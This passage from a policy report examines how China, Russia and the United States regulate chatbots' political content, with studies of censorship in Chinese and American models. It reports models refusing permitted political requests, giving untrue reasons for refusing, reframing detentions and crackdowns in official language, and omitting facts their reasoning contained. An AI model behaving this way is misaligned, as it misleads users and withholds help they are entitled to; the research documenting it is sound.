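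The team must also decide which bank the question belongs in. It is about history, which the model should discuss, but an honest answer is likely to contain banned content. The standards require models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Most teams would presumably put this question in the refusal bank. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions sampled from that bank, so it could answer this one and still pass. If the team put the question in the bank of questions the model must answer, the model would need an acceptable answer, perhaps that the government ended a political disturbance and kept the country stable.

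After the launch, filters check what users type. Under the 2024 document, companies could suspend service to users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, or who were obviously trying to get the chatbot to produce it. The 2025 standard lets each company set and announce its own limits. If a company finds that its chatbot has described the massacre, Article 14 requires the company to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

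The company decides what its chatbot says about 1989, and no official has to instruct it. It has good reason to be cautious. A few unnecessary refusals fit within the 5% allowance, but under Article 21 regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem.

### Values in the training data

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires lawful sources and calls on providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data. The Measures do not direct companies to choose training text for its politics. But a later draft standard on training data, which China finalised in April 2025, treats removing unflattering content about China and criticism of Party rule as part of safety, according to the translators' introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

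China's rules on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, cover programs that imitate a personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and much of it would be welcome in any country. Providers were to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours and have a person take over if someone threatened suicide.

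The same draft also told providers to train on datasets that conform to core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture. Article 7 contains no positive requirement of this kind. Choosing training text for its values builds a point of view into a model, which could then appear in a companion chatbot's conversations about family, work or loneliness, even when the user had not asked about politics.

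### China's case for its rules

Article 1 of the Chinese central government's Measures lists their aims as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. In Article 3, the government promises equal weight for development and security, and "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The testing documents put these aims into practice by dealing with copyright, leaks of personal data and addiction among minors. Under the 2024 document, companies should also watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons.

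A defender of the Chinese rules could also argue that every chatbot reflects somebody's values, as the American digital-rights groups told the Federal Trade Commission, and that Chinese users shouldn't have to accept those of a company in California. This is a good reason for China to have its own models, but a much weaker one for stopping Chinese companies from offering different models or for treating criticism of the government as a safety risk.

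### Russia's law, from March to July 2026

Russia's first draft was closer to the Chinese approach than the law it eventually passed. The Ministry of Digital Development published the draft on 18 March 2026 and invited comments until 15 April, according to a summary by the law firm KKMP, *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The draft aimed to regulate AI in general. According to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026), it had three kinds of approved model, "sovereign", "national" and "trusted", and the first two had to be Russian-made and trained on data from Russian sources.

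T-invariant's critical analysis, *Punished for a Prompt*, quotes the draft's list of traditional values, which begins with life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms, and goes on to patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, "the priority of the spiritual over the material", collectivism and historical memory. The draft also barred users from trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Developers would be liable for illegal output that they knew or should have known was possible, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it.

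Major Russian companies and business associations objected. By June the government had cut the bill to 13 articles and, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports, shifted its focus from controlling the market to supporting large Russian models. It also dropped the trusted category and the detailed rules on liability. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) notes that the law kept "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" as one of its general principles, although this principle had drawn questions.

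The lower house passed the bill in three readings on 7 and 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. President Vladimir Putin signed it, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, the day before Interfax published *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The main provisions of Law 243-FZ took effect on 1 September 2026, and those on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027.

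### What sovereign and national status bring

The law covers only "large foundation models", general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). That threshold is low by current standards. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a developer that wants its model classed as sovereign or national must be a Russian company under Russian control, use Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and obtain confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and traditional values. For a sovereign model, a Russian developer must also carry out every stage of development and be able to repeat it from the beginning. A national model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence.

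The rewards are considerable:

- Developers can get state support, which may include money, property and guarantees.
- They can train on copyrighted works that are publicly available without infringing copyright.
- They get access to government data, apart from personal and secret information.
- Their models may get preference in government purchasing and priority in some sectors, starting with education and public services, according to Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*.
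- The government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed.

A source in the Russian IT industry cited by Meduza expects Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. National status may matter more than it sounds, since bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that nearly all the major Russian models are built on foreign ones. The law firm Denuo names the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of the models developers use.

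A Russian developer that built on a model like Qwen3-8B would inherit the Chinese Communist Party's viewpoint unless it removed that viewpoint through training. A test of Russian values might not detect it, so a chatbot with Russia's official approval could still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

### Who checks Russian models

The law left the checking procedure to the government, and the plan has since changed. In August, Antipov reported that several accredited laboratories would do the testing. Companies would first assess their own models, and the laboratories would then review the results and try to trick the models into breaking their rules. Officials did not intend to write a new list of values, because Presidential Decree No. 809 already contained one.

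The ministry published its draft regulations for comment in late November. They give the job to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with funding from the federal budget. Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) reports that the ministry describes the institute as an independent testing laboratory. The institute is independent of the developers, but not obviously of the government, because it is a state body and depends on state money for the work.

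After the institute gives its opinion, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their agreement. A government commission then makes the final decision, and the ministry enters approved models in a public register. Even if the institute's experts judged a model fairly, officials could still reject it at several later stages.

The draft decree on testing gives less detail than the Chinese documents about what counts as a pass. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), developers must reveal their model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute then sets test tasks and compares the answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as judges. Antipov says the main unsolved problem is translating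 ideas such as justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. Reference answers don't really solve it, because someone still has to decide which answer about historical memory is right.

The Russian draft provides for publishing the test tasks, though no more than once a year, whereas in China each company writes its own questions. If the Russian government goes ahead, critics will be able to read what it asks, but so will developers, who could train their models to pass the test without changing much else.

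The rules were still a draft at the end of November 2026. The ministry plans to bring them into force on 1 March 2027, along with the law's provisions on status.

### A condition and a duty

China's Article 4 is a full ideological mandate. In Russia, a developer that doesn't want official status can skip the values check and still offer its model. The Russian law does not ban foreign models either (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). For now, the Russian rule works much like a procurement condition with extra rewards.

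Russian chatbots without the status are still subject to Russia's other speech laws, which apply to everyone. T-invariant describes how Yandex's assistant avoided questions about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel about a gay romance, while the AI law was still a draft.

The condition could also become more like a duty. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect the government to require sovereign or national models mainly in state information systems, but they warn that the list of systems covered may be broader. Some systems that already use other models have until 1 September 2032 to switch. The government could add to the list without a vote in parliament, and each addition would make it harder for a developer to do without the status.

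A check that is voluntary for developers can still leave users without a choice. If a school may use only approved models, its pupils have no say in whether their chatbot has passed the check. They are also younger than most people who use a chatbot at home, and less able to look elsewhere.

### Russia's case for its law

The law's explanatory note lists its aims as faster AI development, technological independence, security and more efficient government. These are common reasons for supporting a domestic industry, and most of the law's requirements, such as Russian ownership and local data centres, fit them. The values check needs a separate justification. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying that AI models must fully comply with traditional values, and that the government wanted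 to "mark" Russian AI so that it could support its use in critical areas. This explains the state's interest in a label but doesn't justify basing it on a model's answers about collectivism.

Putin said, according to TV Rain, that a model trained on "alien values" passes them on to people without their noticing, so Russia should control the behaviour of its own models to protect society from those values. The small Hong Kong study of moral judgments suggests that his premise is plausible.

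But a model trained on the Russian government's values could influence people in the same unnoticed way, and Putin's argument is no reason to worry less about that. If the danger is that users don't notice, the government could require developers to disclose what they trained a model to favour, and let people choose between models with different values. The drafts of November 2026 require developers to disclose a model's architecture to the testing institute, and the public register will show which models have the status.

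## What official control does to chatbots' answers

Russia's values check has not begun, so the evidence on how an ideological mandate affects chatbots comes from China. When researchers asked Chinese and American models the same political questions, most of the Chinese models refused far more often. One family of Chinese models has come to refuse less often and repeat the official account more often. But chatbots from American companies, which have no duty to uphold core socialist values, also favour or protect repressive governments in some circumstances.

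### Refusals and false answers in Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones in 2023 and 2025. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked each model all the questions in 100 separate conversations, in a random order each time.

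BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Some refusals were hard to predict. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

When Chinese models did answer, they sometimes got the main facts wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range,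 and all language models occasionally make things up, so the refusals are much better evidence of censorship than the errors.

Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refuse more often only because they are weaker, or because their makers are timid about every subject. They asked 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on a censored search engine, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. They also asked the questions in English, since a model that refuses because it was trained on censored Chinese text should refuse less in another language. Models did refuse somewhat less in English, but the language mattered much less than where the model came from.

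ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one released before China's 2023 rule took effect. But it came out of academic research, which could equally explain why it refused less. More direct evidence comes from the Chinese internet regulator, which reported after a 2025 campaign that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove that the rule caused the refusals. The rule is still the best explanation for most of the gap, because it is legally binding, the regulator describes enforcing it, and the refusals are concentrated on the subjects it covers.

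DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so readers can see some of what it leaves out of the answer. In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). Twelve topics (1.9%) produced only an error message or a blank. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This happened most often with the legal system, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment.

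The 1.9% is not directly comparable to the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, while Pan and Xu also counted polite apologies.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for smaller omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given, and compared the two. R1's answers tended to omit references to government accountability, transparency and public mobilisation, and occasionally added phrases typical of state propaganda. V3 may have restrictions of its own, so this method could miss things that both models leave out.

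The comparison group was also small, with only 20 topics unrelated to China. None triggered a blank or an off-topic answer, but even if DeepSeek had dodged those topics just as often, there would have been about a one in ten chance of seeing no off-topic answers. The missing keywords are suggestive and the examples are often striking, but the percentages are rough.

### From refusal to reframing

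*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that counting refusals now misses much of the problem. The researchers tested nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the Hong Kong protests, and in some trials named the subject in words instead. Across 21,708 trials in Chinese and English, they recorded refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's narrative. Most of those answers reframed the issue, though some praised the government or changed the subject.

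The sharpest change was across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Released | Refused | Advanced the official narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The reframed answers described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride", and a detention facility in Xinjiang as a centre for vocational training.

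China's testing standards reward this behaviour. But they date from February 2024, before any of the four models came out, so they can't by themselves explain why the later models differ from the first. Alibaba may have become better at meeting the standards.

The change may also have less political causes. The newer models are somewhat larger, and the last one has a different design. A more capable model presumably recognises more of the people and events in the pictures, and a model can't reframe a protest it hasn't recognised. Newer Qwen models also write about four times as much, which leaves more room for an official phrase. Yang and colleagues found that reframing was much more common when they named a subject in words (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%), which fits the idea that recognition matters. So although the table is good evidence that the answers changed, it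 is weaker evidence that anyone decided to change them.

It is also uncertain how much more the Chinese models reframe than foreign ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every answer, the Chinese models advanced the official narrative in 12.9% of trials, 3.2 times the 4.0% rate of the two foreign models, Pixtral and Llama. When GPT-5.5 labelled the same answers, the Chinese models' rate was only 1.6 times the foreign models' rate. Both AI judges missed more than half the cases that a majority of three human experts identified in a sample of 200, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts often disagreed with each other about what counted.

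### Why reframing is hard to notice

A user who gets a refusal knows that the chatbot is withholding something and that the subject is sensitive. They can then rephrase the question, try another chatbot or look the subject up. But a reframed answer is fluent and on topic, and nothing in it prompts the user to check it.

Official control of chatbots' answers works best on users who know least about the subject. Someone who has read about Xinjiang may recognise "vocational training" as the government's term for detention, but someone who uploads a photograph to find out what it shows lacks that knowledge. Pan and Xu similarly say of text that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test a chatbot and learn little from the result, while people looking for basic facts can be misinformed.

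Automated checks have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues tried a program that looks for the usual wording of refusals. It caught 73% of refusals but under 5% of the answers that advanced the official narrative. An auditor who tracked only refusals would have concluded that Qwen became more open between 2024 and 2025.

### State media in the training text

The two foreign models in that study also advanced the Chinese government's narrative, more often in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%). Mistral, which makes Pixtral, and Meta, which makes Llama, have no obvious reason to promote the Party's views to people who write in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) offers an explanation. It argues that a government that controls its country's press also shapes much of the text available in that country's language,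 which AI companies then train on.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training. They compared its Chinese-language pages with newspaper articles scripted by the Party's Publicity Department and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with this material, which is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still take in most of the matching pages.

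OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested the models for traces of the state material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training text.

To show causation, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama 2, an older Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained each copy of the model further on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80%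 of the time.

The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison is needed because people writing in Chinese might be kinder to China for reasons unrelated to the state. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained further on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on the most scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

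The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not that it changed ChatGPT's. A reviewer for *Nature* objected that commercial models learn from a huge mixture of propaganda, neutral text and critical text, whereas the text the experiment fed to Llama 2 was almost all propaganda. Llama 2 also received it late in training, and models tend to be more influenced by what they learn last. The researchers replied that state material makes up a large share of the Chinese text about politics, but accepted that the experiment was only suggestive.

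They therefore checked whether commercial models showed the pattern the experiment predicted. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects, they did so 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition of democracy.

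Finally, the researchers looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. It would have appeared if people were simply more polite about all governments in those languages.

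The results from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, have held up on newer ones. Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the tests on current models and found that across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more pro-government answers. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model he tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Of the nine models he ranked, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its answers probably reflect its makers' choices in post-training as well as Chinese training text, because if the text were the only influence, its English answers should be closer to those of other companies' models.

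Official control of the press can affect chatbots' answers even if no government intends it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments deliberately set out to influence language models in the past, although it predicts that they will try. (The *People's Daily* values corpus was created deliberately, but its purpose is to train Chinese models.) Governments that control the press also have a practical advantage, because state media are usually free to read and easy to copy, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies for using their articles.

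In a smaller test that used vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence chatbots in the same way, shaping what models say in their countries' languages. An agency that publishes an accurate schedule online may affect chatbots' answers without asking any developer to set a belief target.

### Protest flyers about foreign leaders

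The *Nature* study is about models' answers in different languages. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test that used only English. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026, its researchers sent requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They did this from Australia, where criticising foreign governments is legal.

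The models had to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. Half the targets were in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish some criticism of the authorities. The rest were in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which don't. On average, models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals, so these figures include some answers that a user might not recognise as refusals.

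The averages combine models with very different refusal rates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. The figures were 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

Some of the models' explanations were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and its stated reason in one reply was that it couldn't criticise any political leader in that way. It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not apply in Australia.

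The Board found no such gap in two other kinds of request. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion on a government 41% of the time in both groups, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence. When models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to discourage protest against the restrictive ones. The two DeepSeek models stood out for siding with the Chinese authorities, DeepSeek-V3 in all 60 of its opinions about them and R1 in 84% of its 56.

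The Board could not determine why models refused more requests about restrictive countries, because it had access only to their answers. It lists several possible causes, including biases in the training text, side effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. A model's own explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

### Training text, caution or policy?

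The Board's results make it less likely that the American models had simply absorbed propaganda. If they had, they should have spoken favorably of repressive governments in English, but Llama 4 Maverick didn't. Whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support an authority in one of the five restrictive places, it answered no, usually citing human rights. Yet it refused to write flyers against Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

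Caution is a better explanation for this. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of such answers for permissive countries. Models also refused to write flyers, which someone could use at a protest, more often than limericks. A company that trains a model to avoid putting people in danger may get one that treats all criticism of a dangerous government as dangerous, even when the user is somewhere safe, such as Brisbane. The company would then be protecting that government from criticism without intending to.

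People in Taiwan can criticise their leaders freely, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The gap fits a model that has learned to avoid contested subjects better than one that has merely learned which countries punish criticism.

Companies may be deliberately shielding particular rulers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Llama and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan of Turkey, where the authorities prosecute critics. Google's two models also behaved quite differently, although a Google policy would presumably have covered both. If the two models learned from similar text, this difference is also evidence against training text being the whole explanation. Companies make choices that affect these results, such as how readily a model gives political opinions, but making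 those choices is different from following orders from the Thai or Chinese government.

Differences between countries' models also don't prove that a government mandated them. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how positive the descriptions were. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Chinese models differed depending on whether they were aimed at users abroad or at home. Because they have the same government, their intended market seems to matter as well.

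### How much depends on the law

A legal mandate is probably the main reason for Chinese models' refusals, but official views influence American models mostly in other ways. A government can influence ChatGPT's answers in its own language by controlling the press, and it may discourage criticism in English simply by being known to punish it. Neither method requires a law about chatbots, so neither requires a precedent from another country to justify one. The scripted articles would still be in the training text even if every health agency gave up persuasive chatbots.

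No one has measured how much official influence reaches users by each route, and the studies use measures too different to rank the routes. But a mandate on every provider, unlike the other routes, removes users' alternatives. Without one, an Australian who can't get a flyer from Claude can get one from Grok, and someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer in Chinese can ask again in English. The argument from precedent is therefore mainly about compulsion, and it has little bearing on the official views that chatbots pick up without it.

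## American rules on "neutral" and "accurate" chatbots

The United States has no law like China's that requires every chatbot to uphold official values. The Trump administration has asked for chatbots to be truthful and neutral. Whether this amounts to an ideological mandate depends on who decides what counts as true or neutral, and on how many chatbots the rules cover. An executive order of July 2025 applies only to models that federal agencies buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that could affect any company selling a chatbot to the public.

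### Two principles for models that agencies buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets out two principles for large language models. That December, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to apply the principles.

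The first principle is truth-seeking. When a user asks for facts or analysis, the model must answer truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

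Under that exception, a model can give the case against a carbon tax when a user asks for it, and a vendor can even sell a slanted model if users can easily see what the slant is. An official applying the principle has to decide only whether the developer built in a political view and hid it, not which views are correct. The principle also covers only slants that developers add "intentionally", so it doesn't apply to those a model absorbed from its training text, such as the friendlier answers about the Chinese government that American models give in Chinese.

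Truth-seeking has no such exception, so an agency has to judge whether answers are accurate. This is often easy, but the two principles can conflict when a factual question divides the parties. If one party's politicians call a vaccine dangerous and the evidence shows that it isn't, a truthful model will contradict them, and their supporters may call it partisan. Vought says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but gives no rule for subjects where both matter.

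The order is also less neutral than its principles. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the three digital-rights groups that commented on the FTC's proposal, point out that the order lists ideas the administration objects to: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". All are associated with the American left. Vendors can tell from the order which kinds of bias their customer is most likely to look for.

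### What vendors must disclose

For each purchase, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- the rules on acceptable use of the model
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

A vendor could supply all four without revealing a belief target. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can ask about any training done outside the United States, and about changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any other government, including American states and foreign countries. An agency offered a product built on Alibaba's Qwen could therefore find out that the model came from China, but not necessarily how it was trained to answer questions about Tiananmen Square.

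Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can. Russia's draft rules, by contrast, give the testing institute unlimited access to a model. Vought's memorandum exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. It recommends checks on free open-source models but doesn't require them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

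Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting staff dated 8 May, turns the principles into a contract clause. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for a poem praising a Democratic senator, then one praising a Republican senator, and compare the results.

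Contractors must repeat their checks, normally every year, and warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. They must also include the clause in their subcontracts. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or end the contract.

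The clause is stricter than the order in that it also covers answers that disadvantage a viewpoint by accident, while the order forbids only ideology that developers build in on purpose. Read literally, the clause would cover a correct answer that the HPV vaccine does not cause infertility, because that answer disadvantages the viewpoint that it does. No sensible official would read it that way, since the clause also requires accuracy. But someone in the department still has to decide which viewpoints deserve equal treatment and which are wrong, and the clause gives no test for deciding.

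The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. It excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's facilities, including most of its national laboratories.

These contracts also do little to restrain officials. If officials did change the settings of America.gov, the White House chatbot, so that it stopped discussing the 2020 election, its vendors would hardly be in breach for following their customer's instructions. The government would also be the party entitled to complain of any breach.

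### When buying power reaches further

Unlike a duty on all providers, the neutrality condition lets a company turn down federal contracts and sell the same chatbot to everyone else. That is why Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose nearly all other policy in this area, accept that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases. A government department has to choose some chatbot, and it can reasonably want one that doesn't lecture its staff.

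The difference depends on whether the company can keep its federal product separate. If the government wants only a different system prompt, that costs almost nothing, and Vought's list of useful features includes instructions each customer can add. If it wants different post-training, a developer may find it cheaper to change the one model everybody uses. The public would then get a chatbot shaped for the federal buyer, although no law required it.

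The federal government is such a large customer that a company dependent on its work can't easily refuse a condition, and a bad performance evaluation at the Department of Energy can hurt the company's bids elsewhere in government. The administration also regulates the companies whose models it buys, so they may change their public products too, to please it. The procurement condition would then have become informal pressure, which would be hard to detect from outside because companies rarely explain why a model's answers have changed.

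The Supreme Court has put some limit on this. In 2013, it struck down a requirement that groups receiving grants to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded work. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify the model it buys but probably can't require the company to offer the same model to the public. However, a company that quietly changes its public model to keep the agency as a customer won't challenge the requirement in court.

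### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. An executive order of December 2025 had directed the agency to write a policy statement about state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July and was open for public comment until 31 July. By early December there was no sign of a final version.

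Even a final version would only tell companies how the FTC reads the existing ban on deceptive business practices. It would not be a law, and the FTC would still have to prove its case against a particular company. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that any perceived ideological bias could be enough to start an inquiry. Businesses that adapt another company's model for their own customers also face this risk.

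The FTC's argument has six steps:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, about something that affects their decisions.
2. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible within the limits of technology and resources. The FTC's evidence includes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket".
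3. Consumers believe the promise. According to the FTC, they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
4. A company that steers its system towards an objective that users neither asked for nor would expect is therefore likely to mislead them.
5. This affects their decisions, because people use the promise to judge which system to use or pay for.
6. The company's motive is no defence, and neither is a wish to comply with state law.

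The FTC leaves out ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the agency also accepts that users may want something other than accuracy, such as entertainment.

Its best-known example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are ‘historical injustices’ in the facts". If a company did this, say by altering a war's death toll to make one side look better, its users would have good reason to complain, whatever the company's politics. But there is little evidence that any company does this. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) traces that evidence to a single Fox News article characterising remarks by an Anthropic employee.

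The proposal also covers much more than altered facts. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies could be at risk if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC names "equity" as an objective that might displace accuracy. In its instruction two months earlier, the Department of Energy had reminded staff of the government's duty to serve all citizens "equitably", and its contract clause requires tests for demographic bias. A vendor that adjusted its model to pass those tests might be unsure whether it had to warn its other customers.

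A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is for. According to the passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the notice must make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further an objective is from what users would expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. Arnold & Porter say it isn't clear whether a company could simply tell users that its answers comply with anti-discrimination law.

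Disclosure also weakens the FTC's case against the states. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that make companies deceive their customers, and its main example is Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Sayyed replies that a company could obey that law without deceiving anyone by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling users that it had done so.

### A vaccine chatbot with a hidden aim

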